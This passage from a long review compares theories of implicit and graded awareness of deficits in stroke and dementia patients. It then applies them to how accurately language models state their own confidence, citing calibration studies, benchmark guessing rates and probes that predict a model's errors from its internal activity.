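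Phillips considers a second criterion an unnecessary complication. That is a fair reason to prefer his account when both explain the data equally well, but we can't tell from yes/no answers alone whether the simpler one is true. The change in wording from "see" to "aware" is better evidence for his account, because it is unlikely to have altered what reached GY's visual system. It shows that a patient who denies seeing can sometimes still report some awareness, but it doesn't show that GY has such awareness on trials where he denies any and still answers correctly. Either way, his denials leave out information that affects his choices, which is enough for implicit awareness in the sense used for patients with paralysis.

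A strict criterion explains denied paralysis less well. It can explain why someone with weak evidence of a problem denies it. But to explain why some patients also claim to have just moved the arm, we would have to add a very lenient criterion for reporting movement. To calculate a patient's sensitivity, researchers would also need trials on which the arm does move, or seems to. They could get these by asking about both arms, or by using a realistic false hand that sometimes moves.

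### A damaged network that still showed covert recognition

*Dissociated overt and covert recognition as an emergent property* (Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera, 1993) used a small artificial neural network to show that covert recognition does not require a store of intact knowledge disconnected from awareness, as Schacter's model proposes. Separate groups of simple units represented people's faces, their names and facts such as their occupations. Training adjusted the connections between units until a face led to the right name and occupation. Everything the network had learned was in the strengths of these connections, with no separate list of people.

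The researchers then removed some of the units that processed faces. With enough damage, the network usually failed to name faces correctly, the equivalent of losing overt recognition. But it still showed signs of recognition in three tests based on experiments with patients. It relearned correct pairings of faces and names faster than incorrect ones. Its activity settled into a stable pattern sooner for familiar faces than for new ones. A face also still influenced how quickly it classified a name by occupation, much as faces did for PH.

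A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows how one damaged system can produce both results. Suppose a name needs 10 units of input to overcome competing names, and the right face normally supplies 16. If damage cuts this to 8, the face alone no longer brings up the name. But when the name is printed beside the face, the print has to supply only 2 more units, compared with all 10 beside a stranger's face. The network therefore processes the printed name faster beside the right face.

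Burton and colleagues had already reproduced PH's results in a different model by altering one set of connections. They placed the fault between recognizing a face and retrieving the person's identity, whereas Farah and colleagues placed it in visual processing. The models don't show where the fault lies in a real patient, but they do show that normal-looking interference from a face can come from partial damage to the ordinary route to recognition. Researchers therefore can't infer a separate store from interference alone.

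Damage to a single system should also make covert recognition disappear once too little of the knowledge remains. This could explain why only some patients with face blindness show covert recognition. To test this, researchers would have to check whether the patients without it also see faces least well.

The model accounts less well for the skin responses that Bauer measured, which were not among its three tests. Tranel, Damasio and Damasio reported in 1995 that some patients with frontal-lobe damage recognised familiar faces but did not sweat more when they saw them. Some face-blind patients show the opposite pattern. Because of this double dissociation, the skin response cannot simply be a less demanding sign of the same recognition.

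A single store of knowledge about faces could still explain this. The frontal damage may have blocked the bodily response after normal recognition, just as a broken hand can stop someone from writing down an answer they know. LF's damage may have left him with a signal too weak for him to choose a name but strong enough to make him sweat.

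## Theories of graded awareness

Many of the patients described so far seem to be partly aware of their paralysis. Some adjust their grip to allow for it but still deny it when asked, and others admit it only briefly, when they try to clap and fail. Since the 1980s, researchers have proposed several models in which awareness has parts or degrees. The models differ on what a stroke must damage for a patient to know something without reporting it.

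### One scale or several

Awareness could be graded, varying by degree along a single scale, like temperature. It could also be multidimensional, made up of several things that vary separately, like height and weight.

If awareness is a single quantity, two signs of it should not show a double dissociation, because anyone with enough awareness for the more demanding sign also has enough for the other. A single scale allows only n + 1 of the 2ⁿ possible combinations of n signs, or four out of eight for three signs.

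Real measurements contain errors, so a few patients will show forbidden combinations by accident. But unrelated errors can't make two signs of the same quantity run in opposite directions. If one score is aA plus an error and the other is bA plus a separate error, with a and b both positive, then

cov(X₁, X₂) = ab·Var(A),

which is never below zero. A strict hierarchy, in which each level of awareness requires the one below it, forbids the same combinations as a single scale, even if the levels are quite different abilities. A multidimensional account allows all of them.

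### Modules that lose their link to awareness

DICE (Dissociable Interactions and Conscious Experience) is the best-known model in which intact knowledge is cut off from awareness, an assumption the damaged face network did not require. *Toward a cognitive neuropsychology of awareness* (Schacter, 1990) describes separate modules that process words, concepts, spatial layout and so on, and an episodic memory system that stores when and where recent events happened. The modules and the memory system send their output to a conscious awareness system, and a person consciously knows or remembers something only when that system becomes active. The awareness system in turn feeds an executive system in the frontal lobes, which starts voluntary actions and monitors complex thought.

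Modules also have a direct route to speech and movement that bypasses the awareness system. If brain damage cuts a module's link to awareness but spares the direct route, the module can still speed up a response or bias a guess without the person sensing that they know anything. Damage to the awareness system would affect every kind of knowledge. Schacter thinks such damage rarely explains patients' deficits, because people with amnesia can usually read and people who have lost the ability to read can usually recognise faces.

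Schacter was careful not to infer a disconnection too quickly. Suppose someone reads the word "table" and later, asked to complete "tab" with the first word that comes to mind, answers "table". If they have no record of where and when they saw the word, it will come to mind without any feeling of remembering. This happens because the information that normally makes up a conscious memory is missing, not because anything is disconnected.

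The same explanation covers an experiment in which people with amnesia read baffling sentences such as "The notes were sour because the seams split", which makes sense once one thinks of a bagpipe. Up to a week later, they solved more of the sentences than they had the first time, although they did not recognise them. Schacter argues that the first reading may have changed their general knowledge, while the record of the event was never properly stored. To demonstrate a cut link, researchers would have to find implicit memory for the time and place of the event, and Schacter wrote that nobody had yet done so. He thought face blindness was the strongest case for a cut link, but the network with partial damage has since provided another explanation there too.

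*Unawareness of deficits in neuropsychological syndromes* (McGlynn and Schacter, 1989) applied the model to anosognosia. The awareness system responds only to strong output, which signals a change from a module's resting state. When damage cuts the link to a broken module, the system receives nothing, just as it would from a healthy module at rest, so the patient is not alerted to the deficit. If other broken modules keep their links, the patient will know about those deficits. This could explain why a 76-year-old woman, described in 1937, was well aware of her severe memory loss and her paralysed left arm but denied that her left leg was paralysed. The explanation requires the arm and the leg to have separate links to awareness.

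The model explains why a patient doesn't report the paralysis, but not how the patient could know about it implicitly. In face blindness, the module that has lost its link can still recognise faces, but in paralysis the module itself is broken, and no part of the model records the damage. McGlynn and Schacter left implicit knowledge of deficits as a question for research. They cited older clinical remarks that patients may call a paralysed limb a "dummy" or a "rusty piece of machinery", and may show no surprise on hearing that they need brain surgery.

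If an adapted grip is only a habit, it would come from the model's habit system, which learns skills and has no link to awareness in anyone. The patient's inability to report the adjustment would then be normal, since healthy people can rarely say how they shift their hands when lifting an awkward box.

Schacter reasoned that if a cut link hides a patient's knowledge, it should also hide the module's failures. This predicts that patients with covert knowledge will also be unaware of their deficit. Face-blind patients with covert recognition are a problem for this prediction, because they often know that they can't recognise faces. However, they may have worked this out from everyday embarrassments, which would not require a working link. Another patient, K.C., learned to program a computer although he believed at each session that he had never used one, and he knew that his memory was poor.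 Schacter takes K.C. as evidence that unawareness of knowledge and unawareness of a deficit have different causes.

### Is there a central awareness system?

Bisiach and colleagues proposed in 1985 that each module has its own monitor, with no central system. This readily explains why patients can know about one deficit and deny another. McGlynn and Schacter object that people with head injuries may be unaware that their personality has changed, and personality does not belong to any one module. In DICE, this kind of unawareness comes from damage to the frontal executive system, whereas unawareness of paralysis or blindness comes from damage further back, in the parietal lobes or their connections.

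McGlynn and Schacter acknowledged that some patients with anosognosia have neither kind of damage, and that their model does not explain why the condition mostly follows right-hemisphere strokes. Gainotti (2023), in *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect*, offers an explanation that also does not require a central system. He proposes that language has made the left hemisphere work more consciously and deliberately, while the right works more automatically, so people notice less when the right hemisphere's functions fail.

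Gainotti found that unawareness of neglect was more common than unawareness of paralysis. If right-hemisphere damage harmed a special system for awareness of the self, we might expect the reverse, because paralysis concerns the patient's own body more directly. But Gainotti compared 7 studies of neglect with 15 of paralysis, and the studies used different methods and patients. Patients may also miss their neglect because it is harder to notice. Anyone who looks at a paralysed arm can see the problem, whereas examiners need special tests to detect neglect.

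### A pyramid of awareness, and its revision

Therapists treating people with head injuries need to know what a patient's awareness will let the patient do. Crosson, Barco and colleagues (1989), in *Awareness and compensation in postacute head injury rehabilitation*, distinguished three types of awareness. A man with a poor memory has intellectual awareness if he knows his memory is poor, emergent awareness if he notices that he has just forgotten what a conversation was about, and anticipatory awareness if he foresees that he will forget tomorrow's appointment. Therapists usually draw these as a pyramid with intellectual awareness at the base, because it seems hard to notice or foresee a problem without knowing you have it.

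Each type supports a different way of coping. With intellectual awareness alone, the man can learn to write down every phone message. With emergent awareness he can ask the speaker to repeat something, and with anticipatory awareness he can set an alarm for the appointment. If he has none of the three, someone else has to set the alarm for him. The pyramid therefore predicts which strategies a therapist can usefully teach, but it has no level for a patient who has registered a problem and can't report it.

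Some evidence from head injury fits the pyramid. Hulbig (2026), in *The neurological implications of metacognition*, notes that patients with head injuries often keep fairly good intellectual awareness while their emergent and anticipatory awareness is markedly impaired. Stroke patients with emergent but not intellectual awareness of their paralysis do not fit, because they have the pyramid's second level without its base.

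Toglia and Kirk (2000) argued that a hierarchy misses much of what clinicians see, and proposed a model with two interacting parts instead. General awareness is what people believe about their own abilities before they start a task, and is stored in long-term memory. Online awareness develops as they judge how hard the task will be, monitor how it is going and evaluate the result.

Information flows both ways between general and online awareness. A woman who thinks of herself as a good cook expects an omelette to be easy. If she burns it, the unexpected result may lead her to turn down the heat, and after many such results she may revise her belief about her cooking. General awareness therefore changes slowly, while online awareness can vary from one task to the next with difficulty, familiarity and mood. Someone whose online monitoring still works but whose beliefs no longer update will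 correct mistakes at the stove and deny any difficulty in an interview. The model also allows for the opposite case, in which a person describes the difficulty accurately but then fails to watch for it.

If the two parts are separate, their scores need not be correlated. O'Keeffe and colleagues tested this in *Awareness of deficits in traumatic brain injury* (2007) with 31 patients and 31 healthy people and found no correlation between general awareness and either emergent or anticipatory awareness. *Revisiting the dynamic comprehensive model of self-awareness* (2022), a review of 54 studies, lists similar results in bipolar disorder, Huntington's disease, aphasia and frontal-lobe damage, but two other studies found positive correlations. Null results are weak evidence here, because a study of 31 patients could easily miss a true correlation of 0.3.

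The review also reports that general awareness was more impaired than online awareness in multiple sclerosis and bipolar disorder, while the reverse was true in dementia, stroke, Huntington's disease and traumatic brain injury. This looks like a double dissociation between groups of patients, but the differences between diseases could partly reflect differences between tests. Researchers measured online awareness in very different ways, from counting corrected errors in laboratory tasks to asking patients how well they had just done. One study counted patients' predictions of their own scores as general awareness, while others count such predictions as online awareness.

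### Comparing performance with a stored self-image

Agnew and Morris first published the Cognitive Awareness Model in 1998 to explain why people with Alzheimer's disease overlook their memory loss. It describes in more detail how someone detects a failure. Bertrand, Fischer and Mograbi (2020) summarise its main steps in *Response*. A personal database stores what people know about their own abilities. When they do something, a comparator checks how well they did against the database. The result of this comparison passes to a metacognitive awareness system, and the person consciously knows how well they did only after it arrives there. A mismatch should also update the database, so that the person expects less next time.

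*The Petrified Self 10 Years After* describes three ways awareness of a deficit can fail. In executive anosognosia, damage to monitoring prevents the comparison from detecting the mismatch. In mnemonic anosognosia, memory loss keeps the database out of date. In primary anosognosia, the damage affects the connections that bring information together for awareness or regulate it from above.

Schacter's account of two rounds of golf with a man in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease predates the model but illustrates the mnemonic form. After they left a green, Schacter asked the man where he had just hit his putts. The man could not remember, and said in a shocked tone that his memory must be "a complete mess". A few minutes later he said he had only a slight problem with his memory. He had evidently noticed the failure, but it did not change what he believed about himself.

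An out-of-date database can't explain every case. McGlynn and Schacter mention a man whose legs had been paralysed for many years. He was well aware of the paralysis until he had a brain haemorrhage, after which he denied it. His database should already have contained the paralysis, so the haemorrhage must have made that knowledge inaccessible or damaged something later in the chain.

In 2013 Mograbi and Morris extended the model to implicit awareness. In *The interaction between implicit and explicit awareness in anosognosia*, a commentary on their paper, Moro (2013) explains that they proposed two types of comparator, with damage to one or the other accounting for different forms of anosognosia and for dissociations between implicit and explicit awareness. Their evidence included the emotional reactions of people with Alzheimer's disease to failures they denied. On this account, a mismatch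 can affect mood and behaviour without reaching the metacognitive awareness system.

This fills the gap in DICE, because the model now has a part that registers the failure. It also predicts that patients whose failure signal gets lost on its way to awareness should still become upset, hesitate or avoid the task, while patients in whom no comparator detects the mismatch should show none of these signs. Bertrand and colleagues add that emotion normally marks a failure as personally important. An apathetic patient may therefore detect failures but learn nothing from them, which would be hard to distinguish from not detecting them.

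Detecting paralysis this way also requires an intended movement to compare with what the arm actually does. Langer and Bogousslavsky describe Heilman's proposal that patients who never try to move the arm don't expect it to move, so its stillness doesn't reveal the paralysis to them. Such patients would have no implicit knowledge of the paralysis. But the patients whose lines turned into ovals apparently did intend to move the paralysed hand, so in them the comparison must have failed or its result must have gone unused.

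### Levels of awareness in dementia

Other dementia researchers divide awareness by how complex a judgement it requires. Linda Clare and colleagues published a framework in 2011 with four levels, from lowest to highest: registering that something has happened, monitoring one's performance, judging one's abilities, and reflecting on oneself as a person with an illness. A patient could falter on a memory test because they have noticed a mistake, and still judge their memory to be good. On this view, implicit knowledge of a deficit is awareness at a low level that has not reached a higher one.

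These frameworks also cover what the person is aware of. According to *The use of virtual reality as a perspective-taking manipulation to improve self-awareness*, people with Alzheimer's disease tend to be less aware of cognitive problems than of changes in behaviour, and least aware of problems with memory. Personality, language and culture can influence the higher levels, and expectations formed there can affect what people perceive and remember. Because influence runs downwards as well as upwards, the levels need not form a strict hierarchy.

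Morese and colleagues placed anosognosia at the lower levels of awareness and self-awareness at the higher ones. Bertrand and colleagues reply that whether someone accepts having an illness also depends on complex factors, such as what illness means in their culture. For instance, a woman with dementia might notice each memory lapse but attribute it to normal ageing. She would deny having dementia even though her monitoring was working well. A denial in an interview can therefore come from any level of awareness, and researchers can't tell which from the denial alone.

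### Re-representing signals from the body

According to Fotopoulou and colleagues, the process that turns registering a paralysis into feeling it breaks down in the insula. They built on work by the neuroscientist A. D. Craig, who proposed that the back of the insula first maps signals from the body, and that regions further forward map them again and combine them with emotion and motivation. In his account, this later map, or re-representation, gives people a feeling of their body's condition.

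If a stroke spares the first representation but prevents the second, information about the paralysis could still slow a patient's response to a sentence about disability. The patient would not feel that the arm is paralysed, and would still believe that it works as it did before the stroke. Damage to earlier stages should also remove the implicit signs, which may have happened in the one patient who denied the paralysis and was not slowed.

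The theory concerns awareness that feels personal, so it allows for patients who know about their paralysis only as a fact. Babinski had already described patients who acknowledged their paralysis but did not seem to care, a condition he called anosodiaphoria. They might have learned about the paralysis from a doctor or by looking at the arm, without the feeling that normally comes with such knowledge. Allowing for this impersonal knowledge makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, because nearly any admission of paralysis by a patient with a damaged insula could count as impersonal.

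It also can't fully explain anosognosia. Damage to three networks together best predicted the condition in the comparison of scans from 174 patients, and only one of those networks is involved in emotion and memory.

### Testing one scale against several

The best data for comparing these accounts come from the 12 patients who both lifted large objects and attempted two-handed actions. Five met the criterion for implicit awareness only, three met the one for emergent awareness only, four met neither and none met both. This double dissociation is inconsistent with both a single scale and a strict hierarchy.

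No patient met both criteria, but this could be chance. If the two kinds of awareness were unrelated, five passes on one test and three on the other, spread at random among 12 patients, would have no overlap about 16 percent of the time. The negative correlation between the patients' full scores (−0.68) is stronger evidence against a single scale.

Implicit and emergent awareness could be separate without one getting in the way of the other. All 12 patients had first met a criterion for anosognosia, and this selection could have created a negative correlation between the two. Suppose that they are unrelated among stroke patients in general, and that a bedside interview picks out the third of patients with the lowest total of the two. To be picked, a patient who is high on one must be low on the other. If both kinds of awareness follow bell curves of equal width, the correlation within that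 third is about −0.56. The effect would be smaller with a real interview, which would select patients much less exactly and may not depend on both kinds of awareness.

Moro suggests that emergent awareness may link implicit and explicit awareness, since trying to act can lead a patient who denies a deficit to admit it. If so, patients with implicit awareness should have been the most likely to admit the paralysis when they tried to move, but none of the five did so often enough to meet the criterion. Perhaps the link was damaged in them. Moro notes that in these few patients, poor implicit awareness was associated with damage to the middle temporal cortex and to white matter beneath the frontal lobes. Poor emergent awareness was associated with damage to pathways between the frontal lobes and regions further back.

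Patient PS acknowledged his paralysis in the longer interview but gripped objects as if both hands worked. He is another apparent exception to any hierarchy that treats awareness shown in action as a lower level than awareness expressed in words. However, he may have been repeating what he had been told, so an advocate of the hierarchy could say that he had neither level of awareness.

A multidimensional account fits all these patients, but partly because an account with enough dimensions can fit any pattern of results. To be useful, the dimensions should hold across objects and over time, so that a patient who adapts to a tray also adapts to a basin, and does so again the next week. The grips on the three shorter objects suggest reasonable consistency across objects, since the five patients who met the criterion averaged clearly more of them than the other seven. Nobody has reported whether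 these patients are also consistent over time.

Each dimension may also be graded. Grips varied from the very end of an object to near its middle, and some patients admitted the paralysis sooner than others. Graded dimensions could reconcile the multidimensional view with accounts that place patients on a continuum. *The dual-path hypothesis for the emergence of anosognosia in Alzheimer’s disease*, for example, describes a possible continuum from lack of concern about a deficit to outright denial. *Modulating the default mode network with deep TMS*, from April 2026, treats unawareness of cognitive decline as a matter of degree, which researchers can measure by comparing patients' ratings with those of people who know them. But this comparison would produce a single score even if awareness had several separate dimensions.

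Other recent reviews have moved towards combining explanations. Langer and Bogousslavsky (2025) conclude that each theory of anosognosia explains some of the findings and that several mechanisms probably act together. Hulbig's 2026 summary of the Cognitive Awareness Model keeps the failed comparison central and adds that emotion may influence this comparison when the truth is too hard to bear. Such combinations are plausible because large strokes rarely damage only one system, but they are even harder to refute than the separate theories.

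Larger studies could settle some of this. About 85 patients, seven times the number who lifted the trays, would give a study a four-in-five chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.3 between two kinds of awareness. The study would have to include patients who know that they are paralysed, so that selection does not create the correlation, and repeat each measure to estimate how much of a low score is due to chance. If the correlation across all these patients were clearly positive, a single scale would again be a serious possibility, and the five patients who showed only an adapted grip would need another explanation.

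## What language models say about their own chances of success

Doctors assessing anosognosia can get different results from an interview than from drawings of everyday tasks. Researchers face a similar problem when they ask a language model how likely it is to be right, because its estimate depends on both the model and the wording of the request. They need to know how accurate these estimates are before they can tell whether the model's internal activity contains anything that the estimates leave out.

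### Ways of asking

Researchers usually ask a model to state its chance of being right as a percentage. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues surveyed 53 papers on how models express uncertainty in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) and found that most relied on prompting and used only numbers. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), early models such as GPT-3.5 gave percentages in multiples of 5, mostly between 80 and 100. People like round numbers too, and the paper suggests that the models may have been imitating how people write about confidence.

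People usually express doubt with words such as "probably", but researchers have to turn these words into numbers before they can score them. Studies reviewed by Ulmer and colleagues found that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17 to 89 percent, with an average of 42. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used human ratings to assign values to 115 expressions, from "impossible" at 0 to "definite" at 0.99. They then had two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, use such expressions when answering questions.

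When scored with the human values, the expressions ranked right answers above wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests. On science questions, GPT-4o's expressions beat two standard methods, one based on output probabilities and one on repeated sampling. But on school maths problems its AUROC was below 0.5, so it tended to word its wrong answers more confidently than its right ones.

The models also used some of the words differently from people. "Possible" signalled much less uncertainty from a model than from a person. If a model writes "possible" beside answers that are right 80 percent of the time (an invented figure), a reader who takes the word to mean a 42 percent chance will trust those answers too little.

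The prompt in this experiment included the list of expressions, so the results don't show how much a model hedges when nobody asks it to. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from excerpts. It was wrong 67 percent of the time, but it hedged in only 7.5 percent of its responses and never declined to answer.

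Researchers can also tell a model that it may answer "I don't know". This shows which questions the model attempts and which it declines, but not how confident it is.

Another method, P(True), is partly a report and partly a measurement. Researchers show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and record the probability the model assigns to the word "True", whether or not the software then picks that word.

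If these methods all measured the same estimate, they should give similar results. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence with P(True) on trivia questions, using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the confidence and the result. Lower scores are better, and random numbers scored between 0.26 and 0.29.

For Olmo-3-7B, stated confidence scored 0.27, about as bad as random numbers, while P(True) scored a much better 0.17. Qwen3-8B did better with stated confidence, which scored 0.25, than with P(True), which scored 0.33, worse than random. The choice of method could therefore change which model's confidence a researcher trusts. Showing the models three examples of confidence reports did not help on these questions, and made Qwen3-8B's score worse.

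On school maths problems, all three models in the comparison scored below 0.05 for their stated confidence, where lower is better. A model could score that low without distinguishing the problems it will solve from those it won't. If it solved 95 percent of them and stated 95 percent confidence every time, it would score 0.0475.

### Near-maximum confidence in small models

Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, tested seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that had been trained to follow requests. Cacioli asked each model 524 trivia questions and told it to state its confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer. On average, the models gave a confidence of 95 or more in 91.7 percent of usable replies. This rate ranged from 72.4 to 96.8 percent across models, and two models never gave a confidence below 50.

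When Cacioli asked for confidence in words instead of as a percentage, offering ten categories from "No chance" to "Almost certain", five of the models answered fewer than 5 percent of the questions correctly. The same five had answered 59 to 76 percent correctly when asked for a percentage. Cacioli told the models to classify their confidence in "the answer above" without any explanation, but they had not yet given an answer. Some may have named a category and skipped the question.

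One of the seven models writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its stated confidence tended to be lower when its reasoning was longer (a correlation of −0.41, or −0.36 after controlling for question difficulty). So stated confidence can vary with how the model reached its answer, even when it is usually near the maximum.

The experiment used only one wording to ask for percentages, and the software always picked the most probable next token. Other prompts might get more informative reports from the same models. Cacioli cites research in which Gemma 3 27B, a larger model, gave more varied percentages.

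### Overconfidence, poor ranking and constant answers

A confidence report can fail in three ways that call for different remedies. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It states 95 percent confidence in 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and 75 percent in the other 50, of which 20 are right. It is overconfident by 15 points in the first group and 35 in the second. But its confidence still tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones (AUROC 0.71), and anyone who knows its record can correct the stated figures to 80 and 40 percent.

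If the model instead states 70 percent confidence for 50 of its 100 answers and 50 percent for the other 50, and 30 are right in each half, its average confidence matches its accuracy of 60 percent. But its AUROC is only 0.5, so rescaling its confidence would not help separate right answers from wrong ones.

A model that states 95 percent every time makes no distinctions at all, though a different prompt might bring some out.

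Cacioli's small models came closest to reporting the same confidence for every answer, which limits how well their reports could rank the answers. For example, a model might get 40 of 100 answers wrong but report the same top confidence for 90 and lower confidence for 10. Even if all ten low ratings go to wrong answers, the AUROC can't exceed 0.625, because the other 30 wrong answers have the same rating as the right ones. The actual models had AUROCs between 0.527 and 0.683.

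Cacioli's screen classified all seven models' confidence percentages as invalid. It counted any confidence of 50 percent or more as high, so it would also reject a model that stated 95 percent for reliable answers and 60 percent for doubtful ones. This hardly matters for six of the models, which stated 95 percent or more in over 87 percent of their replies. The seventh did so in 72.4 percent of its replies and may have made some useful distinctions that the screen did not measure.

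Commercial models vary more. Ulmer and colleagues examined five and found calibration errors of up to 44 percent. In some cases the models' hedges and emphatic phrases matched the correctness of their answers perfectly, while in others the models tended to hedge when they were right and be emphatic when they were wrong.

### How often leading models answer wrongly instead of declining

In its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* test, the firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software, and does not penalize them for declining to answer. The test's "hallucination rate", or guessing rate, is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has a rate of 10/40, or 25 percent.

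The rates differ widely between models. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55 percent for the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

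Model size does not explain the differences, since LFM3-1.7B, with only 1.7 billion parameters, has a rate of 8 percent. The rate can also change within one model. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4 percent at medium effort and 11 percent at high effort, a setting that lets it reason for longer.

Rates have also changed quickly from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose slightly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88 percent in late 2025, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*.

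Artificial Analysis changed the set of questions in October 2026, so the older figures are not strictly comparable with the newer ones. But GPT-6 Astra scored 51 percent before the change and 50 percent after it, so the new questions are unlikely to explain a fall from 88 to 4 percent. Overclaiming therefore seems to depend on how developers build and configure a model.

A low guessing rate does not necessarily make a model more useful. The table shows what four models did with every 100 questions. Some figures are calculated from Artificial Analysis's net scores (right answers minus wrong ones), and all are rounded.

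| Model (effort setting) | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum) | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher guessing rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it knows more and so has fewer chances to guess. Gemini 4 Argon is almost never wrong, but it leaves half of the questions without a full answer.

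In signal detection terms, the guessing rate mainly reflects a model's criterion for answering. A model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of 0 percent without distinguishing what it knew from what it didn't. To measure how well a model makes that distinction, researchers would also need to know how many of the declined questions it would have answered correctly, for instance by asking those questions again and requiring an answer.

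### What a poor report leaves open

A model that is confidently wrong may not have registered its error, unlike a patient who denies a paralysis that they have registered. If its training text repeatedly gave the wrong birth year for a minor painter, the model may produce that year in the same way as it produces correct ones, with no trace of the error in the computation. It would then resemble the patients in Heilman's proposal, who never try to move the arm and so have no failed movement to notice. Calling a wrong answer a "guess" can be misleading here, because Artificial Analysis counts wrong guesses and well-learned mistakes the same way.

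Cacioli's *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) illustrates how stable errors can be. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, with some randomness in its word choice. It was right all ten times on 48 percent of the questions and wrong all ten times on 36 percent. On a separate set of 1,000 questions, the number of correct answers out of ten predicted almost perfectly whether the model's usual answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.999. But this figure is weak evidence of what information the model had, because the researcher needed the answer key to count the correct answers.

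Cacioli's study of seven models has a similar problem. Questions that were easier for the models tended to get higher average reported confidence (a correlation of 0.50). This shows that the reports contain a little information about individual questions, especially when averaged over the seven models. Cacioli concludes that the models have information about them that is missing from the reports, but the correlation doesn't show this because it comes from the reported percentages.

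Showing that a model's stated confidence leaves out information about its errors requires a second measurement on the same answers. Gemma 3 4B gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7 percent of the 1,000 questions but answered only 57 percent correctly, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. Cacioli also measured how widely the model spread its probability over the possible first tokens of its reply. This measure had an AUROC of 0.701, so the token probabilities contained information about errors that the stated confidence mostly left out.

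## Predicting a model's failures from its internal activity

Gemma 3 4B's token probabilities predicted its errors, but they are only its final output, and the layers before them may contain more information about those errors. Researchers look for this information with correctness probes, which they train on answers marked right or wrong.

*A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the early work. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained an extra output on a model to predict whether the model could answer a question. Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 probe separated true statements from false ones with an average accuracy of 71 to 83 percent. Orgad and colleagues later found that information about correctness is concentrated in particular tokens, especially those of the answer. *Confidently Wrong* (July 2026), a paper on financial questions, treats it as settled that internal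 activity contains information about correctness. What the probes respond to is much less settled.

### Training and testing a probe

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used one of the simplest probes. They gave trivia questions to six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and saved each model's activity at the last token of the question, before it had written anything. Then they marked the model's answer.

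Their probe consists of two averages. Let μ₁ be the average activity before right answers and μ₀ the average before wrong ones. The direction from wrong to right is w = μ₁ − μ₀, and the midpoint is m = (μ₁ + μ₀)/2. The score of a new question with activity h is

score = (h − m)·w / |w|,

where |w| is the length of w. Suppose that the activity had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 3) before right answers and (1, −1) before wrong ones. Then w is (3, 4), its length is 5, and m is (2.5, 1). A new question with activity (2, 4) scores (−0.5 × 3 + 3 × 4)/5 = 2.1. The score is positive, so the probe predicts a right answer.

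The researchers set aside 10,000 questions to choose the best layer for each model. Performance was poor in early layers and levelled off around the middle of the network. They then tested the probe on new trivia questions and, without retraining it, on five other kinds of question.

They compared the probe with each model's stated confidence and with an outside predictor. They trained the outside predictor on the same marked answers but gave it only the text of each question, which a separate OpenAI model had turned into numbers. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models.

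| Questions | Probe | Stated confidence | Outside predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (used for training) | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| School maths word problems | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

On the four factual sets, the probe ranked answers better than stated confidence did for every model. The comparison is a little unfair because the probe learned from marked answers and the models got no such feedback, though 160 examples were enough for the probe to perform robustly. Stated confidence was clearly better only for Llama 3.3 70B, on simple arithmetic (0.91 against 0.84 for the probe) and on school maths problems (0.60 against 0.50).

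On trivia, the outside predictor did better than the probe for five of the six models, so those results alone give little evidence about the inside of the models. The transfer results are more informative, because the probe beat the outside predictor in 17 of 18 comparisons on birth years, cities and medals. Having learned that a model does badly on opera doesn't help the outside predictor with questions about cities, whereas the probe evidently used something that the subjects share.

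The probe did not generalise to school maths problems, where it scored between 0.50 and 0.60. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained separate probes on the smaller sets, most of the probes' directions were also nearly at right angles to each other. Some of these probes had probably learned cues that were associated with success on only one kind of question.

### Problems that need long reasoning

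Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes directly on maths and programming problems, again using activity from before the answer. These probes did better than the trivia probe had on maths. For the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe's AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a predictor based on the words in the problem.

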